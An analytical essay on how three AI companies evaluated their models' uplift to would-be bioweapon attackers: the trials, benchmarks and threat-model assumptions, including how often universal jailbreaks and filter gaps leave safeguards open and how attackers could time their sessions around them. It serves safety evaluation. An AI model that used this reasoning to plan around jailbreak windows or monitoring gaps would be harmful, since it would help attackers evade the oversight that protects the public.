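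By the same calculation, novices could become the larger problem as models improve. An expert who already succeeds one time in ten can become at most ten times as likely to succeed, while a novice who reached the expert's level would become a thousand times as likely. But the calculation treats all attacks as equally harmful. If experts' attacks would kill many more people, as OpenAI's Critical threshold implies for new weapons, a smaller number of expert attacks could matter more. Experts might also be more or less inclined to attack than other people, and two historical cases aren't enough to tell which.

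Evidence from 2025 mostly suggests that models were better at supplying knowledge than practical skill. OpenAI asked its seven outside specialists, who each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent, how much it would help people with different levels of expertise. They expected the largest gains for graduate students and for researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience and judgement. They thought the model might save these users days of research by doing it in minutes. Inexperienced users, such as undergraduates with some knowledge of biology, would still need practical skills.

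The specialists, however, thought the real threat would come from a resourceful novice who was willing to persist. The model still made errors that could cause even a partly experienced person to lose months of work and thousands of dollars. Someone with money and patience might keep going after several such setbacks, while someone with neither would probably give up. This favours Anthropic's assumption of a funded attacker over Google DeepMind's assumption of a low-resourced one, though Google DeepMind may be right that people with fewer resources gain more from a model that makes fewer mistakes.

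These were the opinions of seven people after a few hours' use, and other experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Anthropic was also unsure and funded longer studies to find out. Experts who tested Deep Think for Google DeepMind also gave different estimates of an attacker's chance of success without the model. The second row of the table above, like the last two, is therefore hard to fill in with real numbers.

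On this evidence, the 2025 models probably helped people with some laboratory experience who lacked knowledge of a particular field more than they helped complete novices or leading experts. These people far outnumber virologists and are much more likely than engineers to carry out an instruction correctly. Anthropic's "intermediates" are close to this group, but the company used them only as a comparison in a test.

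If models help experts before they help novices, a threshold that refers only to novices will trigger too late to protect against experts. The companies reduced this problem in 2025 by raising their safeguards before confirming that their models had reached the thresholds. Only OpenAI dealt with it directly, by planning for experts as well as novices before it released ChatGPT agent.

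## Whether the tests used people like the attackers named

The most direct way to test whether a model would help a particular kind of attacker is to recruit people who resemble that attacker, give the model to some of them, and compare how the two groups do. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported such a test for their 2025 releases. Google DeepMind reported none for Deep Think and relied on experts' judgement. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison counted one such trial at Anthropic and none at the other two companies, but it did not include the quizzes that OpenAI published that month.

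| Test | Who took part | What they did | Safeguards | Attacker in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planning trial | Paid outsiders whom Anthropic calls novices | Wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon in up to two days | Removed | Person with a basic STEM background |
| OpenAI, quizzes | Contractors trained in STEM fields other than biology | Sat two one-hour written quizzes | Apparently on | Novice |
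| OpenAI, expert testing | Seven specialists | Used the model for three to five hours and filled in a survey | Removed | Novice |
| Google DeepMind, expert testing | Fifteen specialists | Worked through attack scenarios and estimated the uplift | New safeguards not yet in place | Low-resourced actor |

Whether the safeguards were on matters as much as who took part. A test with safeguards on measures how much help gets through them, so a low score may mean either that the model has little relevant knowledge or that its refusals worked.

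### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic hired its participants through two firms, SepalAI and Mercor, divided them into groups of eight to ten, and asked them to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a Claude model without safeguards, including its extended reasoning and research features, but no advice on how to use it well. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

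The internet group scored 25% on average. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the internet group's, which gave an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 1.53 times in an earlier round.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range, but the company still considered the result too close to rule out the CBRN-3 threshold, which seems right for such small groups. Each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so if both were wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

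The upper line is harder to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that five times the internet group's 25% would be 125%, and that Anthropic did not say whether a plan could score more than 100%. If it couldn't, no model could have crossed that line in this trial. Anthropic's alternative line, a gain of 80 percentage points, would also have been impossible to reach, because a group that starts at 25% can gain at most 75 points. The trial may have been able to show that a model was below the threshold, but not that one had reached it. That was enough for Anthropic's main purpose, which was to see whether it could rule the threshold out.

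Anthropic doesn't describe the participants' education in the system card, but it has said elsewhere that it recruited novices with STEM backgrounds and no biology experience. If these participants were the same kind of people, they closely resemble the CBRN-3 attacker. But Anthropic assumes that this attacker has funding and up to a year, while the participants had two days. They were also doing a paid job, and someone who wanted a weapon would probably try harder. Extra time and effort could raise the scores of both groups, so it isn't clear whether the ratio would rise or fall.

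The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 improved a novice's written plan, but much weaker evidence that the novice could have carried out the plan and made a weapon. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, although Anthropic later reported that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer.

Specialists from Deloitte also spent three days questioning versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with and without safeguards. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but both models made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Novices are less likely than experts to notice such errors, so this finding is more reassuring about the attacker in CBRN-3 than about a trained one. Deloitte had advised on the threat models, marked the planning trial and written one of the knowledge tests, so several of Anthropic's results depend on one firm's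 view of which steps are hard.

### OpenAI's quizzes

OpenAI's participants fit its definition of a novice fairly well. OpenAI first tested the method on experienced testers without biosafety backgrounds, then had a vendor recruit the contractors. Everyone spent at least a day getting to know ChatGPT agent, then took two quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about a particular biological threat. They could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and ChatGPT agent for the other.

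| Topic | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Second | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Judging by the published margins, an effect of 0.6 would have been a gain of about 14 percentage points on the first topic and 16 on the second.

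OpenAI then ran a one-sided test of whether the agent's effect was greater than 0.6. A small p-value, usually below 0.05, would have been evidence that it was. The p-values were 0.95 on the first topic and 0.99 on the second. If the true effect had been exactly 0.6, results this low or lower would have turned up about 5% of the time on the first topic and 1% on the second, which is fairly good evidence against a large effect.

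OpenAI compared the results with 0.6 rather than zero, so a small gain could produce a high p-value, just as no gain could. A high p-value is therefore not evidence that the agent made no difference. A rough calculation from the published margins gives a plausible range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15 on the first topic, and from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11 on the second.

The participants used a pre-launch version of the ordinary product. OpenAI doesn't list the safeguards in its account of the quizzes, but it reports the quizzes under safeguard testing, and it mentions safety training and early filters for a jailbreak exercise on the same kind of pre-launch product. The agent therefore probably refused some of the questions, and the quizzes measured OpenAI's protections more than the model's abilities. The results support releasing the agent with those protections. They can't show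 that it was below the High threshold, which concerns what the model could do without them. OpenAI reported no trial in which novices used the helpful-only version.

This also makes the two companies' results hard to compare fairly. Anthropic's novices improved a lot and OpenAI's hardly improved at all. But Anthropic's novices had two days and a model without safeguards, while OpenAI's had an hour and a model that could refuse, so these figures don't show which model would have been more useful to an attacker.

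To measure the agent's full ability, OpenAI relied on seven outside experts, who used the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. On knowledge and troubleshooting questions, they thought it performed about as well as a specialist in the subject.

These experts expected people with laboratory experience to gain more, but they saw the persistent, resourceful novice as the real threat. The quizzes could not test for such a novice, because an hour is too short to show much persistence and money does not help in a written test. The experts' warning is therefore compatible with the quiz results, since a novice who gains little in an hour might gain a great deal over several months.

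Eight people from SecureBio also tried the helpful-only agent. They found it about as good as o3, but better on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions of that kind, chosen because o3 usually got them wrong, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Two of SecureBio's virologists spent about ten hours with the agent and found that it could handle more parts of a complex request at once than earlier models. People like these know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so their results are closer to what the experts in OpenAI's Pathway 2 might get from the model than to what a novice might get.

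### Google DeepMind's expert estimates

Eight internal and seven external experts tested Deep Think. Google DeepMind asked them to assess every stage of an attack, based on what a low-resourced actor would need. It also surveyed them on how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the attacker would save. The experts thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. This assessment and the model's general capabilities were the two main reasons Google DeepMind decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

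None of the participants stood in for the attacker, so the experts had to imagine what a low-resourced actor could do. Experts can, however, consider stages of an attack that no company could ethically ask volunteers to carry out, and they can allow for a lack of money or equipment, which a quiz can't.

The drawback is that experts often find it hard to imagine not knowing their subject, so they may read a vague answer as a clear instruction because they fill in the gaps without noticing. Google DeepMind could have checked for this by giving some of the model's answers to untrained people and asking what they would do next. It published no such check and no figures from the survey, so outsiders can't tell how large "substantial" was or how much the fifteen disagreed about it.

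### What the benchmarks compared

Much of the other evidence came from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a model answers without a human user. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, based on the model documents available in June 2025.

In benchmarks, people only provide a score for comparison, and most of them are experts. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. Experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and Anthropic treated that score as its threshold for concern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded that score, so Anthropic could no longer use the test to decide whether Opus 4 needed more protection than its predecessor.

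OpenAI's results were more mixed. On questions about practical knowledge that is rarely written down, all the models it tested scored above 63%, which only about a fifth of PhD experts did. On a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the typical PhD scientist, who scored 42%. Deep Think beat the next best Gemini model on every benchmark that Google DeepMind reported.

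A model that outscores virologists doesn't necessarily enable an engineer to outscore them. Anthropic assumed that the model could stand in for an "uplifted novice" on a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and would have been concerned if it had matched or beaten experts on 27 of them. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic considered the marking unreliable. A real novice might ask the wrong question or misunderstand a correct answer, so the assumption probably overstates how much the model's knowledge would help one.

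By Anthropic's standards, Opus 4's results were more concerning on two long virology tasks that it had to complete by itself. The company took a score below 50% to rule the threshold out and one above 80% to rule it in. With five attempts at each task, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. No novice took part in these tests either, and the model may do on its own what a novice would struggle to get it to do.

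Google DeepMind said the information in its multiple-choice questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a high score doesn't settle whether a model could help someone cause such harm. By mid-2025 most scores were high, so the companies needed another way to find out how much their models would help an attacker.

### How the companies answered their critics

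The main criticism of the 2025 tests was that none of them involved laboratory work. Ho and Berg described two objections that the tests did not fully address: making a weapon takes physical skill that people learn only by practice, and it requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. They thought the first objection might be somewhat overstated. They noted that people more worried about the danger could reply to the second that many others already have access to suitable laboratories. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but found the danger plausible enough that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding its safeguards.

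Anthropic accepted much of the criticism. In its system card, it called written trials substantially weaker proxies for real attacks, because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. It said that, out of caution, it had still set a similar limit on uplift. It also said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, which it did not publish.

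In September 2025, Anthropic gave a fuller answer. It agreed that it would worry less if practical difficulties were enough to stop any novice, but it had some evidence that they might not be, from the small laboratory pilot in which everyone did surprisingly well. It argued that the planning trials showed it was at least plausible that a model could help a non-expert more than the internet could. It was also helping to pay for a much larger laboratory study, through the Frontier Model Forum and together with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit.

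OpenAI made weaker claims for its quizzes, saying they were "not a perfect proxy for real world conditions" but gave some additional reassurance. Google DeepMind acknowledged that a real attack would be difficult and prone to failure, but did not say how its experts' estimates accounted for this.

These answers are good enough to justify adding safeguards. If a written test exaggerates what a novice could do, the company ends up with protections it didn't need. A quiz or a plan would be much less convincing as a reason to remove safeguards, because any way the test understates the danger would then matter more. A test lasting two days, or an hour, may well understate what a patient attacker could do.

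### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the larger study, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, came out in February 2026. It reported an eight-week trial that the research group Active Site ran at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, so it is almost certainly the study Anthropic had described.

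The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks, which included growing cells and producing a harmless virus, together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received only the goals, and had to work out how to reach them and which of the available materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

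Claude Opus 4 was available throughout and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks. The models ran without their separate safety filters. Unlike helpful-only models, they could still refuse requests, but the tasks were ordinary laboratory work that a model has little reason to refuse.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models seem to have helped more with parts of the work. Of the participants with a model, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without one, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Those with a model also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the tasks, the group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

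Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, and the low end would mean that models made success less likely. Like OpenAI's quizzes, the trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few people in either group completed them that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

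The participants were similar but not identical to the attackers named in the companies' thresholds. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. Half were from biological fields, so OpenAI would not have recruited them for its quizzes. About a third were from other STEM fields, which makes them the closest match for CBRN-3, though most had probably not finished a degree. The other 18% were from the humanities and other subjects and would mostly fall outside both companies' definitions.

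The trial's laboratory matches Anthropic's assumed attacker much better than Google DeepMind's. Participants had free use of a fully equipped workspace and a stock of materials. Those conditions are close to what Anthropic assumes, an attacker with funding, but the low-resourced actor Google DeepMind describes would first have to get these things. Hong and colleagues noted that the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and that participants never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. The trial therefore gives evidence of how well novices worked once the equipment was in place, but very little about whether a low-resourced novice would get that far.

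The trial also gives a reason for caution about expert estimates like the ones Google DeepMind used. Specialists and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, had forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. They overestimated both groups, and the AI group did not show the large advantage they expected. Google DeepMind's experts had used Deep Think themselves and were answering a different question. But if specialists can be this wrong about what novices will do in a laboratory, a survey of fifteen experts is a weak basis for estimating what an attacker could do.

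The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* adds that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as high.

### Why the novices did not do better

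One explanation for the result is that models can't teach practical skill through text. The participants' opinions fit this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those with access to models thought less of them at the end of the trial than in the second week. If this explanation is right, better models would make little difference to a novice, and models would be far from reaching the companies' thresholds.

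*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, found a second explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It concentrated on a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them by hand. Choosing the pieces requires only reasoning, so a good model should be able to help.

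In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials but only 12 completed the task, so most of them seemed to have failed at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded in the practical part, compared with 21% of all 56.

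This changes what the trial implies about future attackers, because developers can fix wrong advice. If poor lab technique had been the main obstacle, a novice in 2026 would be little better off than one in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes. The newer models also coped better with badly written questions, which matters a great deal for people who don't know the right terms. However, they studied only the models' advice, not whether it would help novices succeed more often, and said only that future trials could find greater uplift.

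The participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong in an experiment. Yet people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more practice with a chatbot may not have been enough. Previous experience of biology also made no clear difference to how much the models helped with that task. This is only weak evidence against the view that people with some training gain the most, because nobody in the trial had much laboratory experience.

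### Trials since the laboratory study

Novices seem to gain far more from AI on computer-based tasks than on physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. The review attributes the difference to models being more helpful with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

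Anthropic's trials have moved toward more skilled participants. In 2026 it tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, could help biologists with PhDs write detailed virology plans. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on that model's system card, records an average of 4.3 critical failures for people using Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete set of procedures. In a second trial, on planning a catastrophic attack, the assessors found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

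These participants would count as experts under CBRN-3, so the trials are evidence about the trained teams in Anthropic's higher threshold, though they are still written exercises. Progress between models was also uneven. Opus 4.6 did worse than the model before it, which suggests that differences of one or two failures may be partly due to chance.

Laboratory trials with experts would be much harder to run. Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the aim is to make something new, according to a post by one of the laboratory study's authors for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four leading models came out during the trial, and a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The post proposes running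 such trials about twice a year, alongside the quicker tests that companies can do for each model, and having safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

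## The shared assumption that an attacker needs weeks or months of help

All three companies expected an attacker to question the model many times over a long period. Anthropic assumed the attacker would make dozens of queries over "weeks if not months". OpenAI studied how someone might make a weapon and concluded that an attacker would have to probe the model persistently for weeks or months. Google DeepMind gave no figure, but wrote that making a CBRN weapon takes a long time and that substantial progress would require many interactions.

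The companies assumed that their attacker would be closer to a novice, who needs help every time something goes wrong. An experienced attacker might need help only briefly, even on a long project.

### How long use helps the defender

An attacker who keeps coming back for help is easier to catch, as Google DeepMind argued directly. OpenAI said it would find and respond to misuse before it led to severe harm. That is much easier if months pass between the first dangerous answer and an attack. As an invented example, if each session carried a 10% chance of getting the user banned, someone who needed 12 sessions would have a 72% chance of being caught.

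The assumption also explains the attention to universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use to someone who needs dozens of answers. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks that mostly preserve the quality of the answers. OpenAI called preventing universal jailbreaks "the core area of focus" of its work, and its bug bounty asks researchers to get through a series of steps with a single strategy. Google DeepMind relied less on this reasoning, since it also tested its safeguards against jailbreaks that work only on a particular question.

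An attacker who uses a model for weeks or months gives the company more chances to detect them, but only if the company monitors that use. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had given less priority to offline monitoring, the slower checks on past conversations, because the results had not been actionable enough.

Anthropic disclosed a more serious gap in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the biological filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review, so an attacker among those contractors could have come back every day for months without becoming more likely to be flagged.

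### Where the assumption may have come from

Anthropic attributed the assumption partly to outside experts. Its activation report says that discussions with Deloitte, SecureBio and others "underscored" that most of the ways AI could add to CBRN risk involve long processes and repeated interactions. Those discussions included the Frontier Model Forum's workshop.

SecureBio was also one of the outside groups that reviewed OpenAI's threat model. Its connection to Google DeepMind's assumption is much weaker. Google DeepMind evaluated Deep Think with an early version of SecureBio's virology test, but that test measures what a model knows, not how long an attacker would need help. Google DeepMind said that external partners helped develop its threat models but didn't name them.

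The workshop is another possible common source. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, so staff from all three companies could have heard the same experts there. But Anthropic didn't say who attended, and neither of the other two mentions the workshop in its account of its threat modelling.

Because of this overlap, the three statements are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. If SecureBio's specialists overestimated how long an attacker would need help, Anthropic and OpenAI could both have adopted their mistake. The overlap doesn't show that the assumption began with SecureBio, that any company copied another, or that the assumption is wrong. Three separate groups could easily have reached the same view by considering how hard the work is. Settling the question would require the full threat models, which the companies kept private.

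The companies also had a practical reason to favor the assumption, because their safeguards work best against an attacker who seeks help over weeks or months. That makes it more important for someone outside the companies to test the assumption.

### One day in five to ten

Anthropic was the only one of the three to estimate how often its defences would fail. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". It gave several reasons:

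- Intensive testing had found very few such jailbreaks.
- The filters cover a narrow range of topics, so few people have a reason to defeat them.
- Anthropic expected to hear about new jailbreaks through its bounty scheme and its monitoring of public forums.
- It expected to fix them quickly. In one experiment, building an updated filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, although putting a new filter into service could take days.

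In the same experiment, training a filter on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. These are good reasons to expect jailbreaks to be rare, but Anthropic did not show how it calculated one day in five to ten from them, so the figure is probably best treated as an informed guess.

A simple example shows how much the length of help matters. Suppose each day has the same chance *p* of a working public jailbreak being available, independently of other days, and an attacker can fit in one session on each day that one is. An attacker who needs *n* sessions will take *n*/*p* days on average. For 12 sessions, that is 60 days if a jailbreak is available one day in five and 120 days if it is available one day in ten. Without the filters, the attacker would finish in 12 days, so the filters add an average of 48 or 108 days.

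An attacker who needs only one session has a much better chance. The probability of at least one open day in a 30-day month is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is between 96% and 99.9%.

Open days would probably come in runs, because a published jailbreak keeps working until the company fixes it. Anthropic said it could often adjust its filters within one to ten days. The last two rows of the table therefore assume runs of ten open days, with a run starting every 50 or 100 days.

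| Illustration | Open 1 day in 5 | Open 1 day in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random days: average time to complete 12 sessions | 60 days | 120 days |
| Random days: chance of at least one session within 30 days | 99.9% | 96% |
| Ten-day runs: average time to complete 12 sessions | 69 days | 144 days |
| Ten-day runs: chance of at least one session within 30 days | 78% | 39% |

If open days come in runs, the attacker who needs one session is much less certain to get it within a month, but still has a far easier time than the attacker who needs 12. With or without runs, an attacker who fits several sessions into an open day finishes sooner. This only works for questions the attacker can think of in advance, because an experiment may fail and raise new ones when no jailbreak is available.

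The illustration leaves out several things that would make an attack harder, one of which is that a jailbroken model often gives worse answers. Anthropic tested this with three groups of eight people who had STEM backgrounds but no biology experience. They had two or three days to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a protected model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unprotected model did much better than both. Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might degrade the answers less. The groups were also small, and the jailbreak group lost some time to technical problems.

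A working jailbreak can also take effort to use. In Anthropic's public challenge, people who had got answers to seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours to get the last one. They had a grader to tell them whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would not have.

Bans like those described in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* would stop some attackers before they had all the help they needed. A ban sets back someone halfway through 12 sessions much more than someone who needed only one session and has already had it.

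The filters may also have been open less often than Anthropic estimated. By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no case in more than six months when a highly effective universal jailbreak had been publicly available. If the filters had a one-in-ten chance of being open each day, six months without a case would be practically impossible. If they were open one day in 50, 12 sessions would take 600 days on average, and the chance of at least one session within a month would fall to 45%. However, Anthropic had taken longer than it hoped to fix jailbreaks it learned of privately. A similar delay in fixing a public one would keep the filters open for more days in a row.

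The estimate also covers only publicly known jailbreaks. In a footnote, Anthropic said that if its output filters failed and let harmful answers through, it would treat this as similar to a period with a jailbreak available, "although worse". It expected such failures to be rare. The filters were off on the contractor platforms for eleven months.

### Could one conversation be enough?

Anthropic raised the main objection to this assumption, which is that a non-expert might get a usable plan quickly and then carry it out alone. It set this case aside because it expected continuing advice to help an attacker much more than a plan alone.

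Anthropic also pointed out that its filters try to block dangerous answers in short conversations, and that most jailbreaks seemed to lower the quality of the answers. But it accepted that it could be less sure of having reduced the risk if short conversations were enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic's planning trial gives some support to both sides. Claude Opus 4 greatly improved novices' plans in two days, so a model can provide a lot of planning help quickly. But all of those plans had critical failures, so someone who followed one would probably get stuck and have to go back to the model.

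The laboratory trial of 153 novices is less helpful to Anthropic's argument. Participants had eight weeks, yet those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Continued advice may still be useful, since people who are struggling may ask more questions, but the best available laboratory evidence doesn't show the benefit Anthropic expected from it.

OpenAI found no large benefit from ChatGPT agent when it gave novices one-hour quizzes, which are close to a test of a short conversation. But it didn't give the novices a jailbreak, so the result offers some reassurance about ordinary users and none about someone with a working jailbreak and an hour to use it.

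In its reply, Anthropic also compares only how much each kind of attacker would gain, but the risk also depends on how many attackers get the help. Suppose, again using invented figures, that long help adds ten times as much to an attacker's chance of success as one conversation does. If the safeguards let only 5% of attackers get long help but 96% get one conversation, the short conversations add almost twice as much risk overall. As safeguards get better at stopping patient attackers, short conversations, the case Anthropic set aside, make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

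The companies planned to reconsider their assumptions. OpenAI said its analysis was sensitive to its assumptions about attackers' motivations, resources and effort, and about the types of uplift AI might provide, and it planned to revisit them as conditions changed. The type of uplift probably matters most here, since an attacker may need fewer conversations with a model that carries out a task than with one that only explains it.

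Anthropic listed how long an attacker needs access among the things it would monitor. If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its case, its Responsible Scaling Officer had to investigate and act within 30 days. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept the assumption, repeated its doubt about short conversations, and gave much the same reply.

By August, Anthropic was also using this assumption to judge the harm from a real failure. The Next Web reported that the company thought the gap on its contractor platforms was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason is much weaker if one conversation can give an attacker enough help.

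Anthropic had better evidence from the conversations themselves. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This evidence relies on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts, but not on any assumption about how long an attacker needs.

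### Do the models of 2026 need less time?

SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent could handle more parts of a complex request at once than earlier models could, an early sign that newer models might shorten the time an attacker needs. OpenAI published this finding in the same system card that assumed an attacker would need weeks or months of help. The finding and the assumption can both be true, because experiments take time and new problems come up along the way. But someone who can ask for several things at once needs fewer sessions. In the random-day illustration, going from 12 sessions to three cuts the average time from 60–120 days to 15–30 days.

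Anthropic still emphasised long projects when it tested its newer, more capable models. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said it studied help with long, multi-step tasks "as opposed to studying single prompt-and-response threat models". The results were consistent with the model giving information specific and actionable enough to save even experts substantial time. That suggests each conversation is now more useful, though it doesn't show how many conversations an attacker would need.

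Anthropic reported that people who tested Mythos 5 on chemical weapons tasks found that its first plans were often too optimistic and needed revising, and that its estimates changed when users asked again. An attacker who relied on the first plan alone would therefore be taking a considerable risk. But the model tended to lose track of constraints during long sessions, which makes prolonged help less valuable than the companies assumed.

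An agent can also carry out many steps after a single request, so work that once took several conversations might take one. The filters could still intervene at many points, because OpenAI's system already scanned the agent's use of outside tools as well as the user's messages and the final answer. But the company would have much less time to discover a jailbreak, fix it or ban the user before the work was finished.

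The best test would give similar novices different amounts of time with the same model and compare how far they got. None of the chemical and biological evaluations that Anthropic listed for Mythos 5 did this. On the evidence so far, newer models probably reduce how long an attacker needs help with planning and other computer work. It is much less clear that they do so for laboratory work, where the attacker can't know in advance what will go wrong.

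Some of the newer safeguards depend less on whether an attacker needs weeks or months of help. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology questions, which works on the first question as well as the hundredth. The block also stopped many legitimate questions. In Anthropic's own apps, blocked questions went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model with narrower filters, so even a person with only one question might still get an answer.

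## Who is expected to steal the model weights

A thief who copies the model weights escapes the company's filters, monitoring and bans. The model's own refusals would be little protection either, because further training can probably remove them easily, as Anthropic acknowledges in its policy.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had to decide which attackers to protect their model weights from. In 2025, Anthropic published a list of these attackers, Google DeepMind cited an outside security scale, and OpenAI described them only in general terms.

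### Anthropic's list of thieves

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy divides the attackers as follows.

| Kind of thief | Inside the standard | Outside the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and activists | Criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, and hacktivists, who break into systems for a political cause | None named |
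| Terrorists | Terrorist organisations | None named |
| Companies | Corporate espionage teams | None named |
| Exceptionally capable non-state groups | None named | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing, able to build new kinds of attack on flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| States | State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
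| Insiders | Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have that access or can request it, and any employee working for a state |

Whether the standard covers an attack by a state depends on the method. It covers an intelligence agency that sends the same malicious email to thousands of firms, but not one that designs an attack for Anthropic alone. The distinction makes sense as a limit on what Anthropic promises, though its security staff can't know in advance which kind of attack a state will choose.

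In the activation report, Anthropic summarised the exclusions more broadly, as nation-state attackers and "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors". Security specialists use "APT" for skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time, and there are many more than ten such groups. Anthropic probably meant this as shorthand, but someone who read only the activation report would think the standard excluded more attackers than it does.

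Anthropic still has some protection against the attackers it excluded. It considered six routes to theft, including physical attacks, among which it listed forcing employees to help. It added more than 100 security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5–10% range Anthropic expected in its policy. Many of these controls would also hinder a state, and the exclusion means only that Anthropic doesn't claim they would be enough.

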